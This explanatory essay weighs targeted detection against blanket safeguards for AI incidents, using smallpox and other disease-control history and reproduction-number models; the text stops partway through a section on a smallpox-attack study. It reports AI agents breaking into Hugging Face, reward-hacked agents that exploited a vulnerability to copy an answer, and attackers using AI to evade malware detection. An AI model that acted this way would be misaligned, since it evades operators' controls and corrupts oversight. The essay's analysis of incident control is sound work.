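# Targeted Detection and Containment versus Blanket Mitigation for AI Incidents

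## The two strategies and the terms needed to compare them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or breaks the limits people have set for it. People who run or regulate AI systems have two broad ways to keep incidents rare. A *targeted strategy* means finding particular cases of dangerous behaviour or misuse and acting on them and any linked cases. *Blanket mitigation* means applying the same safeguard to every user, model or use, whether or not anyone has seen anything suspicious. Health services have long had the same two options for controlling disease, as they can isolate the sick and trace their contacts or vaccinate the whole population. Much of the theory for comparing the two strategies comes from epidemiology.

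If a company learns that a few accounts are using its model to break into computer systems, it can find and ban those accounts without affecting other users. Or it can withdraw the capability from all users, which also stops security staff who use it to break into their own employer's network and find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did some of each in 2026.

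Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included a group that targeted more than 20 organisations and whose methods fit Russian state espionage, and suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it. Anthropic cut off the activity in each case and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. The weakness of this approach is that investigators can find a case only after someone has done something wrong. In one of the ShinyHunters breaches, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and one attacker worked for roughly three weeks on a stolen API key, the credential by which a program connects to a model.

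For its strongest models, the company took the other course. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. If a classifier detects a cybersecurity request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, no matter who is asking. Most biology and chemistry requests are handled the same way. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of caution and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests. In early data, they triggered in under 5% of sessions. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5. Anthropic has since loosened the restriction. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2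 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with no loss of robustness according to Anthropic. Organisations can now apply for the less restricted version.

Anthropic's investigators found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. That may well be a success for the blanket safeguard. But by the end of August, Fable had been out for less than three months and had been offline for part of that time. Investigators also can only count the cases they find.

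### Watching and restricting

Each strategy involves two decisions that people often treat as one: whom to watch and whom to restrict. A company may screen every request but restrict only a handful of accounts, which combines universal watching with targeted restriction. Smallpox control used the same combination in a method called *surveillance-containment*. Health workers searched whole districts for cases, but isolated only the patients they found and vaccinated only the people around them. Watching and restricting can each be universal or targeted, so there are four possible combinations.

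| | Restrict particular cases | Restrict everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Watch particular cases** | Follow up a tip about one group and ban its accounts | Cut every agent's access to what its task needs, and examine an agent only when there is cause |
| **Watch everyone** | Screen all traffic and ban the accounts that break the rules | Screen all requests and withhold hacking help from every general user |

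An investigation that starts from a tip belongs in the top left corner. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short account of how the company's investigators work, lists intelligence partners and open sources alongside its own detection tools as sources of leads. Investigators can follow a partner's lead without looking at anyone else's traffic, but only if someone outside the company has noticed the activity.

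Most enforcement at scale begins with monitoring everyone. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026. These bans were still targeted, because each fell on an account that the company judged to have broken a rule. The rules cover where the service is available as well as what people do with it. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail to study, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of all bans involved conduct that serious.

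Fable 5 combines universal monitoring with universal restriction. When Anthropic introduced the classifiers, it also adopted a rule to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that staff can spot attacks spread over many requests. The company logs human access to the data and promises to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. Even so, monitoring everyone takes some privacy from every customer, including those who never trigger a block.

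A policy can also restrict everyone while monitoring hardly anyone. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. It comes from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies responsible respectively for technical standards, signals intelligence and the security of civilian infrastructure. The guidance recommends giving agents access only to the information, systems and tools that their tasks need, and limiting their network connections to an approved list where possible. It also recommends monitoring, but the access limits work without it. For example, an agent with no password to the payroll system cannot use one to log in, whether or not it is monitored.

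A strategy is targeted or blanket depending on whom it restricts, and a targeted order can become a blanket one in practice. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an alleged way to bypass their safeguards. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026), Anthropic suspended the models for all users and said it had no other way to comply. Presumably it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, which it would have needed to do to restrict only foreign users.

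### Misuse and misbehaviour

The break-ins that Anthropic's investigators disrupted were *misuse*: a person directs the harm, and the AI system does roughly what that person asks. In *misbehaviour* the system acts outside its instructions. (Attacks on AI systems themselves are a separate matter, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists them apart from harms due to misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.)

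In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the main driver of the intrusion as a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI's investigation found evidence that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and in some cases they received rewards after doing so. One agent that had to recreate a program exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and received the reward.

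There is no account to ban in a case like that. If training produced the tendency, it is a *shared defect*, meaning that every copy of the model has it, and one case is evidence about all of them. A shared defect weakens the argument for dealing with cases one at a time, because another copy may do the same thing for an unrelated user.

Investigators also need different evidence for misuse than for incidents in which an agent acted on its own. A person who misuses AI leaves traces in accounts, servers and work habits, but may be trying to stay hidden. The espionage group that Anthropic disrupted used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. To reconstruct what an agent did on its own, investigators depend on the operator's records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers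 keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available on request. A company can still fail to notice incidents involving agents it runs itself. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI rated two incidents "critical" that it had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened.

How an operator contains an incident depends on the cause. An operator can respond to misuse by closing accounts and revoking stolen keys. It can stop a misbehaving agent and take away its permissions, and if the defect is in the model, it will have to retrain or withdraw the model.

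Some cases are hard to place in either category. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, and the agent follows that text as an order. To the operator, this looks exactly like an agent misbehaving on its own, but the US agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed because an adversary directed them. An investigator may therefore have to find out who gave the instruction before classifying the case.

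### What counts as an incident

The agencies write SI, for "super intelligence", where most people write AI. They define an *SI control incident* as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether these set the limits of the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An *SI control near-miss* is an occurrence that did not lead to such an incident "but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

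The term "control incident" is narrower than "AI incident" as defined at the start, because it excludes misuse. A criminal who uses Claude to steal data from an airline's database has caused an AI incident but not a control incident. A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as at Hugging Face, but an agent that makes unauthorised payments has caused a control incident even if it didn't break into any system.

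Suppose fifty agents run overnight, and someone has left a working administrator password where they can read it. If two agents use it to get past the operator's controls without being told to, that makes two incidents. If none does, the exposed password is still one near-miss. The count of two is debatable because the US definition allows one occurrence to involve several agents, so another person might count both break-ins as one incident.

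Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a broader definition of an incident. Before releasing an advanced system, its provider would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. The provider would then report as an incident any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, if the provider had claimed that the model cannot help a non-expert find and exploit software flaws, a single case of a non-expert doing so with the model's help would count as an incident, even if it caused no damage. Ortega points to nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences, where reporting rules already cover near-misses. However, companies with different arguments would count different events, so their totals would not be comparable.

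### Rates, detectors and spread

A count of incidents means little without the *exposure*, the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. If incidents rise from ten in a million sessions to twenty in four million, the count doubles but the rate halves, from ten per million to five. The number of accounts that Anthropic banned rose nearly eightfold in half a year, from the 1.45 million reported for July to December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). More abuse, more users, better detectors or stricter rules could each explain the rise, and the published figures don't include the exposure needed to help distinguish between them. Counts also depend on who is willing to publish incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, includes 24 incidents from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models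 and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a detector catches. A detector that catches 90 attackers out of 100 has a sensitivity of 90%. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks the technique that had prompted the US restrictions in over 99% of cases. That figure measures sensitivity to a single known technique, so it is little guide to how well the classifier would catch techniques that nobody has reported yet.

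The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags. If it flags 10 of 1,000 harmless accounts, the rate is 1%. Companies seldom publish this rate, and similar figures can mislead. Anthropic overturned about 11% of appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 (42,000 of 398,000), but most banned users did not appeal. Fable 5's classifiers triggered in 5% of sessions, which is a more useful figure. It includes both correct and mistaken blocks, but if nearly all sessions are harmless, the false-positive rate per session cannot have been much above 5%.

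The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new cases that each case causes. If every stolen API key lets an attacker steal two more, R is 2, and ten stolen keys lead to twenty more, then forty. If only every second key leads to another, R is 0.5, and ten keys lead to five, then two or three, until the spread stops. Any outbreak dies out if R stays below 1. *Silent spread*, written θ, is the share of onward spread that occurs before a case can be recognised or comes from cases that can never be recognised. If a case causes three others, and one of them occurs before anyone could have noticed the original case, θ is one third. R and θ do not apply to failures caused by a shared defect. If fifty copies of a model fail in the same way because of such a defect, no copy has infected another, so R cannot be used to predict whether another copy will fail.

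*The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* (Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek, 2006) describes the trade-off between the two strategies in epidemiology. Measures that concentrate on observed cases use resources efficiently but often fail to control an epidemic, because some infected people go unobserved. Measures directed at the whole population will most likely contain it, but at high cost. Contact tracing lies between the two because it targets the contacts of known cases, among whom unobserved cases are most likely to be found.

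The choice between the strategies depends first on whether containment can keep up with the spread. If each case leads to more than one other before anyone can act, finding cases will not end the outbreak, however well investigators do it. If containment can keep up, the choice depends on how much harm each strategy lets through and how much harmless work its safeguards block. Even if a targeted strategy does better overall, it works only if detectors find enough cases without overwhelming staff with false alarms, people report the cases they see that detectors miss, and investigators can stop each case and reach the others linked to it. Where containment can't keep up, any of these other conditions fails, or a single missed case would be one too many, some safeguards have to cover everyone, and the decision is which ones.

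## What smallpox control showed about targeting

When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, it relied mainly on blanket vaccination, with a target of at least 80% of each country's population. The disease was then endemic in 33 countries and caused 10 to 15 million cases a year, of which health authorities heard about fewer than 5%, according to *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication* (2017), an obituary of the campaign's director. By the time the last natural case occurred, in Somalia in October 1977, the campaign had moved much of its effort from vaccinating everyone to finding cases and vaccinating the people around them. Smallpox was unusually easy to target, and mass vaccination also contributed to its eradication, so the campaign's success doesn't show that targeting is generally better than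 uniform protection.

### Why high coverage could fail

The 80% target came from the idea of herd immunity. Suppose a patient would infect five people in a population with no immunity. If four of those five are immune, the patient infects only one, and the outbreak stops growing. This reasoning holds only if immune and susceptible people mix evenly, which they often did not.

Central Java is the clearest case. A 1969 survey there found that vaccinators had reached more than 95% of 23 million people, as Cohen (2019) reports in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review of the smallpox literature. Yet the province recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the people vaccinators had missed. That is about 7 cases per 100,000 across the whole population, but about 150 per 100,000 in the missed group, which numbered at most 1.15 million. The highest national rate in 1967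 was 68 per 100,000, in Sierra Leone, according to Breman (2021) in *Smallpox Eradication*. Reporting was too patchy for an exact comparison, but the 95% figure alone would not have shown officials how much danger the missed group was in.

Programmes also tended to count vaccinations instead of people protected. Vaccinators could raise their totals by vaccinating the same schoolchildren repeatedly, while people who were harder to reach stayed unprotected. Vaccine quality was also poor, with no more than 10% of the vaccine in use in endemic countries meeting WHO standards in 1967 (Breman 2021, *Smallpox*). Health services in India and in West and Central Africa gave more vaccinations than there were people in the census, yet the epidemics continued.

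Smallpox outbreaks could occur even where vaccination coverage was high. *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (Lane, 2006) describes an outbreak of 33 cases in the Nigerian city of Abakaliki, shortly after a careful sample survey found that 88% of residents had the skin reaction that marks a successful vaccination. A WHO expert committee had already responded to such failures in 1964 by asking for 100% coverage, which critics dismissed as impossible.

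### Eastern Nigeria and the change of strategy

William Foege, an American doctor in charge of smallpox and measles work in eastern Nigeria, turned to targeting because he had almost no vaccine. In early 1967, by Lane's account, he found a substantial epidemic in Ogoja Province before his first shipment had arrived. He asked friends and medical missionaries in the area to give the little vaccine they had to patients' close contacts, and the outbreak soon ended. "We were surprised to have smallpox disappear within weeks," Foege told PRI (2013), an American radio network. Later in 1967, as civil war broke out, the eastern region switched from mass vaccination to containing outbreaks. In five months it stopped transmission, having vaccinated 750,000 of its 12 million people, about 6%.

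The wider programme followed in autumn 1968. Led by the US agency now called the CDC, it had five years to end smallpox transmission in 20 countries of West and Central Africa. Foege (1998) recalls in *Confronting emerging infections* that the programme changed strategy about a year and a half in. The agency, then called the National Communicable Disease Center, named the new plan "Eradication Escalation". Foege and his colleagues had noticed that smallpox spread slowly and was highly seasonal. Few chains of infection survived the low season from September to January, so breaking one then would also prevent the cases it would have caused in the peak months.

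When active searching began, the number of known cases rose because searchers found unreported cases, then fell quickly. Nigeria had its last case in May 1970, and the region was free of smallpox more than 18 months ahead of schedule. Mali eliminated smallpox with only 51% of its population vaccinated. In Sierra Leone, seven of 13 districts were free of smallpox before mass vaccination was due to start.

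These are before-and-after comparisons, and mass vaccination continued alongside the new method, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The Indonesian province of West Java offered a more direct comparison. One district used surveillance-containment alone, another combined it with mass vaccination, and a third did mass vaccination first and containment afterwards. According to Lane, who gives no case counts, the results persuaded Indonesian officials that surveillance-containment was better. The districts were not assigned at random, so they may have differed in other ways.

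### How surveillance-containment worked

Teams first had to search for cases, because waiting for reports did not work. In Nigeria, official reports covered only about 5% of cases. CDC teams showed photographs of smallpox patients at markets and schools and asked whether anyone had seen something similar. They soon learned that village leaders knew more about local illness than medical officials did. In Indonesia, searchers relied on schoolchildren, who could often tell them which houses had smallpox.

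India needed a much larger effort. Reports there passed through several offices, which delayed and sometimes changed them. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) describes how 130,000 health workers searched whole states for ten days at a time, visiting every village and eventually every house. They aimed to reach 90% of houses every two months. At first they found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India's last case came little more than 18 months after the first search.

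Searchers then had to confirm that a suspected case was smallpox. The rash usually made this easy, but severe chickenpox could look similar. Kerrod, Geddes and colleagues (2005) report in *Surveillance and Control Measures during Smallpox Outbreaks* that 2.6% of chickenpox diagnoses during an outbreak in Liverpool in 1902–03 turned out to be smallpox. The city made doctors report chickenpox too, to help catch these mistakes. False alarms also took more effort to check as real cases became rare. Near the end of the campaign, one worker in Ethiopia walked for 15 days to check two reports, and both patients had chickenpox.

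The next step was to isolate the patient. In West Africa, many families hid their sick because they saw the smallpox hospitals as a death sentence. Programme staff switched to isolation at home, where relatives could provide better care. They vaccinated the carers, supplied food and hired guards to keep the patient in until the scabs fell off. This made isolation more humane and gave families less reason to hide cases, so it probably helped staff find them.

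Staff listed everyone the patient had met since falling ill. They also mapped the houses and counted the residents in every village within 5 km to check whether they had missed anyone. They alerted health authorities in the place where the patient had probably caught the disease and in every place the patient had visited since. Many CDC staff had learned contact tracing while investigating sexually transmitted diseases in the United States.

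Vaccinating a contact within about three days of exposure could still prevent smallpox. Teams tried to vaccinate every contact, which often meant returning at night for people who had spent the day at a market or in distant fields. They then vaccinated the contacts of those contacts, often the entire village. This second ring guarded against two likely failures, a vaccination that did not produce immunity and an infected contact whom nobody had listed.

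Finally, the teams kept checking contacts for fever and isolated anyone who developed it, usually before that person could infect others, because patients became infectious only after three or four days of fever. Clinics sent weekly reports even when they had seen no cases. India paid a reward for each confirmed report and raised it from 25 to 100 rupees as cases became scarce. Donald Henderson, who directed the global campaign, thought that nothing encouraged reporting more than the prompt arrival of a team. Programmes also measured how long they took to learn of each case and how long new cases kept appearing after control measures began. A country had to go two years without a case before WHO would certify it free of smallpox.

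### A randomised trial of ring vaccination

Nobody randomly assigned districts to surveillance-containment or mass vaccination during the smallpox campaign. The best experimental evidence on this kind of targeting comes from Guinea in 2015, near the end of the West African Ebola epidemic. *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial that tested a new vaccine on the people around each confirmed patient.

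After a laboratory confirmed a case, the researchers listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. These people formed a "ring", typically of about 80. The researchers randomised each ring only after closing its list, so nobody could choose its members based on its assignment. They offered vaccine immediately to eligible adults in 51 rings and after 21 days to those in 47 others. *The ring vaccination trial*, which sets out the design, says nobody received a placebo because many in Guinea and abroad objected to leaving vulnerable people unprotected when a vaccine that might work was available.

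The researchers counted only laboratory-confirmed cases that began at least ten days after randomisation, because people who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could protect them. They found none among the 2,108 people vaccinated immediately and 16 among the 3,075 eligible people in the delayed rings. The vaccine's estimated efficacy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 68.9% to 100%.

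That comparison is somewhat uneven because the first group contains only people who accepted the vaccine, whereas the second includes people who would have refused it. When the researchers counted only people in the delayed rings who had consented at the first visit, there were 10 cases instead of 16, and the lower limit fell to 63.5%. So the vaccine very likely protected those who took it.

It is less clear whether vaccinating a ring protected the ring as a whole. Among all members, vaccinated or not, there were ten cases in the immediate rings and 22 in the delayed ones. The estimated reduction was 64.6%, but the confidence interval ran from −44.2% to 91.3%, so there may have been no benefit. The National Academies' *Integrating Clinical Research into Epidemic Response* (2017) described the evidence of efficacy as suggestive and noted that the researchers followed participants for only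 84 days. The trial had also stopped randomising early, partly because interim results looked so good, although they had not met the statistical threshold set in advance.

The trial also shows how delay limits ring vaccination. On average, about ten days passed between a patient's first symptoms and the randomisation of the ring. In the next ten days, eligible people in the immediate rings had 20 cases and those in the delayed rings had 21, so vaccination came too late to protect them. The researchers formed no ring around 281 of the 476 cases in Guinea during the trial, mostly because they were still training their teams in the early months.

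All the rings in the trial were targeted, and they differed only in when people received the vaccine. The trial therefore supports one part of the argument, that protecting the contacts of a known case can work if help reaches them in time. It does not show whether ring vaccination would have done better than vaccinating all of Guinea.

### How far the popular story holds

Targeted vaccination was in use long before Foege, who in the popular story ran out of vaccine, discovered that a little in the right places was enough, and thereby ended smallpox. PRI traces the idea to Britain in the 1890s, and health officers in Liverpool were tracing and vaccinating contacts in 1902. Shortly after the Second World War, a doctor, C. W. Dixon, stopped an outbreak in Tripolitania, now part of Libya, by vaccinating the occupants of tents where there were cases, which he called ring vaccination. WHO's 1966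 plan already combined systematic vaccination with surveillance and containment.

In Henderson and Klepac, Henderson gives more credit for the campaign's success to a vaccine of assured potency that survived tropical heat, and to better ways of administering it, than to surveillance-containment. A new two-pronged needle used a quarter of the normal dose, and people could learn to use it in 15 minutes. With reliable vaccine, Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had set up surveillance-containment. Those four countries are strong evidence that blanket vaccination could succeed, at least where the vaccine was good.

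Earlier vaccination probably made containment easier too. Cohen cites estimates that a smallpox patient would infect 3.5 to 6 others, but the field studies Lane describes found that patients rarely infected more than three. Immunity in the surrounding population could explain much of the difference, although patients were also often too ill to move around. Eastern Nigeria's 6% understates how many people were protected, because some of the other 94% would have had immunity from earlier vaccination or from surviving the disease.

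High immunity was not essential to controlling smallpox, however. Kerrod and colleagues estimated that only 9% to 16% of Liverpool's population was fully immune before the 1902–03 outbreak. Officials brought the outbreak under control by isolating patients and vaccinating contacts first, then workplaces, schools and the general public. But it took 15 months, and 2,032 people caught the disease.

Partial immunity could even make smallpox cases harder to find. Many people in Liverpool who had been vaccinated as infants had such mild smallpox that they never saw a doctor. In one household with an unreported case, the family went on working and socialising, and 29 more people caught the disease. In other fields, a blanket safeguard that makes cases less severe without preventing them can also make them harder to detect, which is a reason to check how well detection works after introducing one.

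The biology of smallpox was probably the greatest advantage. Almost everyone who caught it developed a rash that a child could recognise. Patients did not spread it before they felt ill, and transmission usually required long face-to-face contact, so investigators could work out who was at risk. Illness began around two weeks after infection, which gave investigators time to act. The virus had no animal host from which it could return. In the same West African communities, by contrast, one case of measles often led to six or more others, and people caught it in markets and schools, where tracing was difficult. The programme continued to vaccinate young children against measles without waiting for cases.

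Mass vaccination could itself cause deaths. During an outbreak in Edinburgh in 1942, officials traced about 1,700 contacts of 36 patients and also opened vaccination centres to the public. Smallpox killed eight people, and the roughly 360,000 vaccinations given in the city and nearby counties killed ten. This shows that a tiny risk per person adds up when a safeguard covers everyone. It doesn't prove that the vaccinations were a mistake, because we cannot tell how many deaths they prevented.

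### Coercion

Targeting burdens fewer people, but it can burden each of them much more. A mass programme can succeed despite some refusals, but in a ring, a single refusal leaves someone unvaccinated close to a known case, so officials have a strong reason to insist.

Vaccinators in South Asia sometimes used force. Cohen quotes a study by the historian Paul Greenough of the campaign's final years there, 1973 to 1975. In it, Stanley Music, an epidemiologist in the Bangladesh programme, describes workers pulling women and children out from under beds and chasing people who ran. "When they locked their doors, we broke down their doors and vaccinated them," Music wrote. Another historian, Sanjoy Bhattacharya, argues that officials generally used organised compulsion with care and only after broad political and administrative agreement. Both may be right, since workers can use violence to carry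 out a policy that officials adopted carefully. Force was not unique to targeting, because compulsory vaccination also served to raise coverage, but the pursuit of every last contact made force more tempting.

Coercion can also make cases harder to find, as it did in West Africa, where patients were hidden. Fear affected officials too. Some health workers avoided reporting cases because they expected to be punished for letting smallpox spread in their area, and Somalia's government withheld reports until outbreaks had become epidemics. Edinburgh took a gentler approach. It quarantined family contacts for 21 days, and all but one of their employers agreed to keep paying their wages. The remaining contact went to work by day and returned each night for a medical check.

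### Why polio needed mass vaccination

Most people who catch polio never develop recognisable symptoms, but they can still pass on the virus. By the time a team vaccinates around a paralysed child, many silent infections have already occurred, and the team cannot tell where most of them are. Silent spread (θ) was close to zero for smallpox but is high for polio. Even confirming a case requires a specialised laboratory. Poliovirus has circulated undetected in Sudan for up to five years, despite surveillance.

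Countries therefore relied on polio vaccination days, when they tried to give oral vaccine to every child under five. This cleared polio from the Americas about eight months after the target date of 1990. The global programme that followed was meant to take 12 years but was in its 25th when Henderson and Klepac wrote in 2013. Two difficulties are that the vaccine spoils in heat and that each child needs several doses.

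The oral vaccine also contains live virus, which occasionally regains its ability to cause disease. The vaccine paralyses about one person for every one to three million vaccinated, and vaccine-derived virus can spread. An outbreak of vaccine-derived virus in Nigeria caused 278 confirmed cases between 2005 and 2009. Surveillance was still necessary to find these outbreaks and the places where vaccination was failing, but it could not replace vaccinating everyone.

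### Conditions that favoured targeting

Each of the following conditions helped surveillance-containment work against smallpox. Someone considering a targeted strategy in another field can check them against past cases:

- **Recognisable cases.** People without specialist training can spot a case, and a separate, thorough search finds few that they missed.
- **Little silent spread.** Cases become recognisable before they cause others. If investigators often cannot find the source of a new case, this condition probably fails. In Edinburgh they never found it for eight of 13 cases outside the hospitals.
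- **Slow spread.** The time from the start of a case to its containment is shorter than the time it takes to cause the next one.
- **Traceable links.** Investigators can list those at risk from a case, and later cases mostly come from that list.
- **A remedy that works after exposure.** Acting on people or systems already exposed prevents harm, and the remedy has proved reliable in use.
- **No hidden source.** Once the known chains end, new cases stop. Smallpox had no animal host. A shared defect in an AI model fails this test.
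- **Willing reporters.** People who report a case, or who are close to one, do not expect to suffer for it.

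## Test whether containment can outrun the spread

A rough test of whether containment can keep up with the spread needs three estimates: how many new cases each case causes, how much of that spread is silent, and how long containment takes.

### When isolating cases is enough

When a new disease has no vaccine or treatment, health services can isolate people with symptoms, and trace and quarantine their contacts. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, used a mathematical model to work out which diseases these measures could stop. The traditional guide was the *basic reproduction number*, R0, the value of R when nobody is immune and nobody has taken precautions. They found that silent spread (θ) matters as much as R0, because isolation and contact tracing both begin with someone noticing symptoms.

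The effect of isolation alone is easy to derive. Without any intervention, each case causes R0 others. Of these, θ × R0 come from silent spread, which isolation cannot prevent. The other (1 − θ) × R0 come from cases that people can recognise. If isolation prevents a share e of this recognisable spread, the rest still gets through. Adding it to the silent spread gives:

R = R0 × [1 − e(1 − θ)]

The outbreak dies out if R is below 1. Here are two examples in which isolation prevents 90% of recognisable spread (e = 0.9):

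- **R0 = 5 and θ = 0.1.** Each case causes 0.5 others silently and 0.45 through gaps in isolation. R is 0.95, so the outbreak shrinks.
- **R0 = 2.5 and θ = 0.4.** Each case causes 1.0 others silently and 0.15 through gaps in isolation. R is 1.15, so the outbreak grows.

The second disease is half as contagious as the first, yet isolation fails to contain it. Even perfect isolation would only lower its R to 1. Isolation only narrowly contains the first disease, whose R would rise above 1 if e fell below about 0.89 or θ rose above about 0.11.

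Perfect isolation reduces R to θ × R0, so it can succeed only if R0 is below 1/θ. The table compares that limit with Fraser and colleagues' estimates for four viruses.

| Virus | R0 | θ | Highest R0 that perfect isolation could control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS (Hong Kong, 2003) | 2 to 4 | below 0.11 | above 9 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 0.2 | 5 or more |
| Pandemic influenza | below 21 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 2 to 3.3 |
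| HIV | 1 to 5 | above 0.8 | below 1.25 |

The upper limit for influenza comes from a single outbreak at a boys' boarding school, so the true value could be far lower. Fraser and colleagues concluded that isolation alone could control SARS. Smallpox would also need contact tracing, but the two measures together would work even at the highest plausible R0. The researchers expected influenza to be very hard to control even with both measures, and thought neither would have done much against the early spread of HIV.

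The formula leaves out contact tracing, which can reduce silent spread by reaching people before they have symptoms. In the model, tracing every contact cut transmission by a further factor of up to four when isolation was more than 90% effective. But Fraser and colleagues found that equations that treated isolation and tracing as independent overestimated the benefit of tracing, sometimes by a lot, because health workers who miss a case usually miss its contacts too. Investigators of AI misuse have the same problem, since they have no links to follow from an account that no detector flags.

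The formula also assumes that everyone mixes evenly, and it gives only an average. An R below 1 can still mean many cases. Ten initial cases lead to about 200 in total if R is 0.95, but only 20 if R is 0.5.

### The same test for a uniform safeguard

A safeguard that blocks a share v of all spread reduces R to R0 × (1 − v). To end an outbreak on its own, it must block more than 1 − 1/R0 of spread, which is 80% in the first example and 60% in the second. Isolation blocks e(1 − θ) of spread, or 81% in the first example and 54% in the second, so it is just enough to end the first outbreak but not the second.

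Whether containment can outrun the spread depends on the share of spread blocked, which can be much lower than the share of people covered. A vaccine that reaches 80% of people and protects 75% of them blocks only about 60% of spread.

Combining the two strategies can make each much easier. In the second example, isolation had already reduced R to 1.15. A uniform safeguard would then need to block just over 13% of spread to bring R below 1, compared with 60% without isolation. This assumes that the safeguard works equally well on silent and recognisable spread and doesn't make cases harder to recognise. Where those assumptions hold, adding a weak safeguard for everyone may be enough to contain spread that a targeted strategy alone narrowly fails to contain.

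### Delay and limited capacity

The examples so far have assumed that isolation begins as soon as a case becomes recognisable. In practice there is a delay, and isolation can't prevent the spread that happens during it. Fraser and colleagues count that spread in θ, so a delay always raises θ.

The delay a targeted strategy can tolerate depends on the disease. Klinkenberg and colleagues modelled outbreaks in which each case would infect 1.5 others before detection. For smallpox, tracing a third of contacts was enough to contain the outbreak, whether tracing was immediate or took about nine days. At around 13 days, however, small extra delays sharply raised the share of contacts that had to be found, because contacts had begun to infect others before anyone reached them. Tracing barely worked against influenza even without a delay, and a delay of about half a day made it useless. A team that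 has coped well with delays may therefore be close to the point where slightly longer ones would cause containment to fail.

*Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* (Porco, Holbrook and colleagues, 2004) adds a limit on how many contacts staff can trace each day. It simulates ten initial cases in a town of 10,000 and counts an outbreak as contained if it stays below 500 cases. In one severe scenario, staff could trace 30 contacts a day. They contained 99% of simulated outbreaks when it took one day to find a household contact and two to find a workplace or social contact, but only 1% when it took five and ten days.

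Speed was not always decisive, though. Porco and colleagues repeated the comparison under 1,000 sets of assumptions that fitted historical smallpox. In about two thirds of them, faster tracing changed the chance of containment by less than 2.5 percentage points, because other factors already determined the outcome. In about a fifth of them, it changed the chance by at least 20 points.

Extra staff could not make up for contacts that tracers could not identify. When tracers could find only 75% of household contacts and 60% of workplace and social contacts, raising capacity from 50 to 200 people a day increased the share of sets of assumptions under which they contained every simulated outbreak only from about 52% to 53%. More capacity did help when silent spread was moderate. Doubling it from 40 to 80 people a day restored control in every simulation if patients were fully infectious for the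 day before the rash, but made no difference if they were also fully infectious throughout the earlier fever.

Limited capacity also affects how widely a team should search. In one scenario, tracing contacts of contacts reduced the outbreak when staff could handle 40 people a day, but made it worse when they could handle only 20, because it took staff away from the patients' own contacts. Similarly, Demers, Fagan and colleagues (2023) found in *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* that most things that made a disease harder to control were reasons to give fewer of the scarce tests to people without symptoms. Silent spread was an exception. It could justify either more or fewer of these tests, depending on how contagious the disease was and how soon people became infectious. So a team that suspects silent spread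 should not automatically move its investigators from known cases to broad searches.

### The dispute over a smallpox attack

After September 2001, US officials prepared for the possibility that terrorists would release smallpox in a city. The CDC planned to isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts, as in the eradication campaign, and to turn to mass vaccination only if that failed. Edward Kaplan of Yale University and two MIT colleagues, Craft and Wein, modelled an attack that infected 1,000 people in a city of 10 million. CIDRAP News' *Study says mass vaccination far better than targeted response in smallpox attack* (2002) gives their results:

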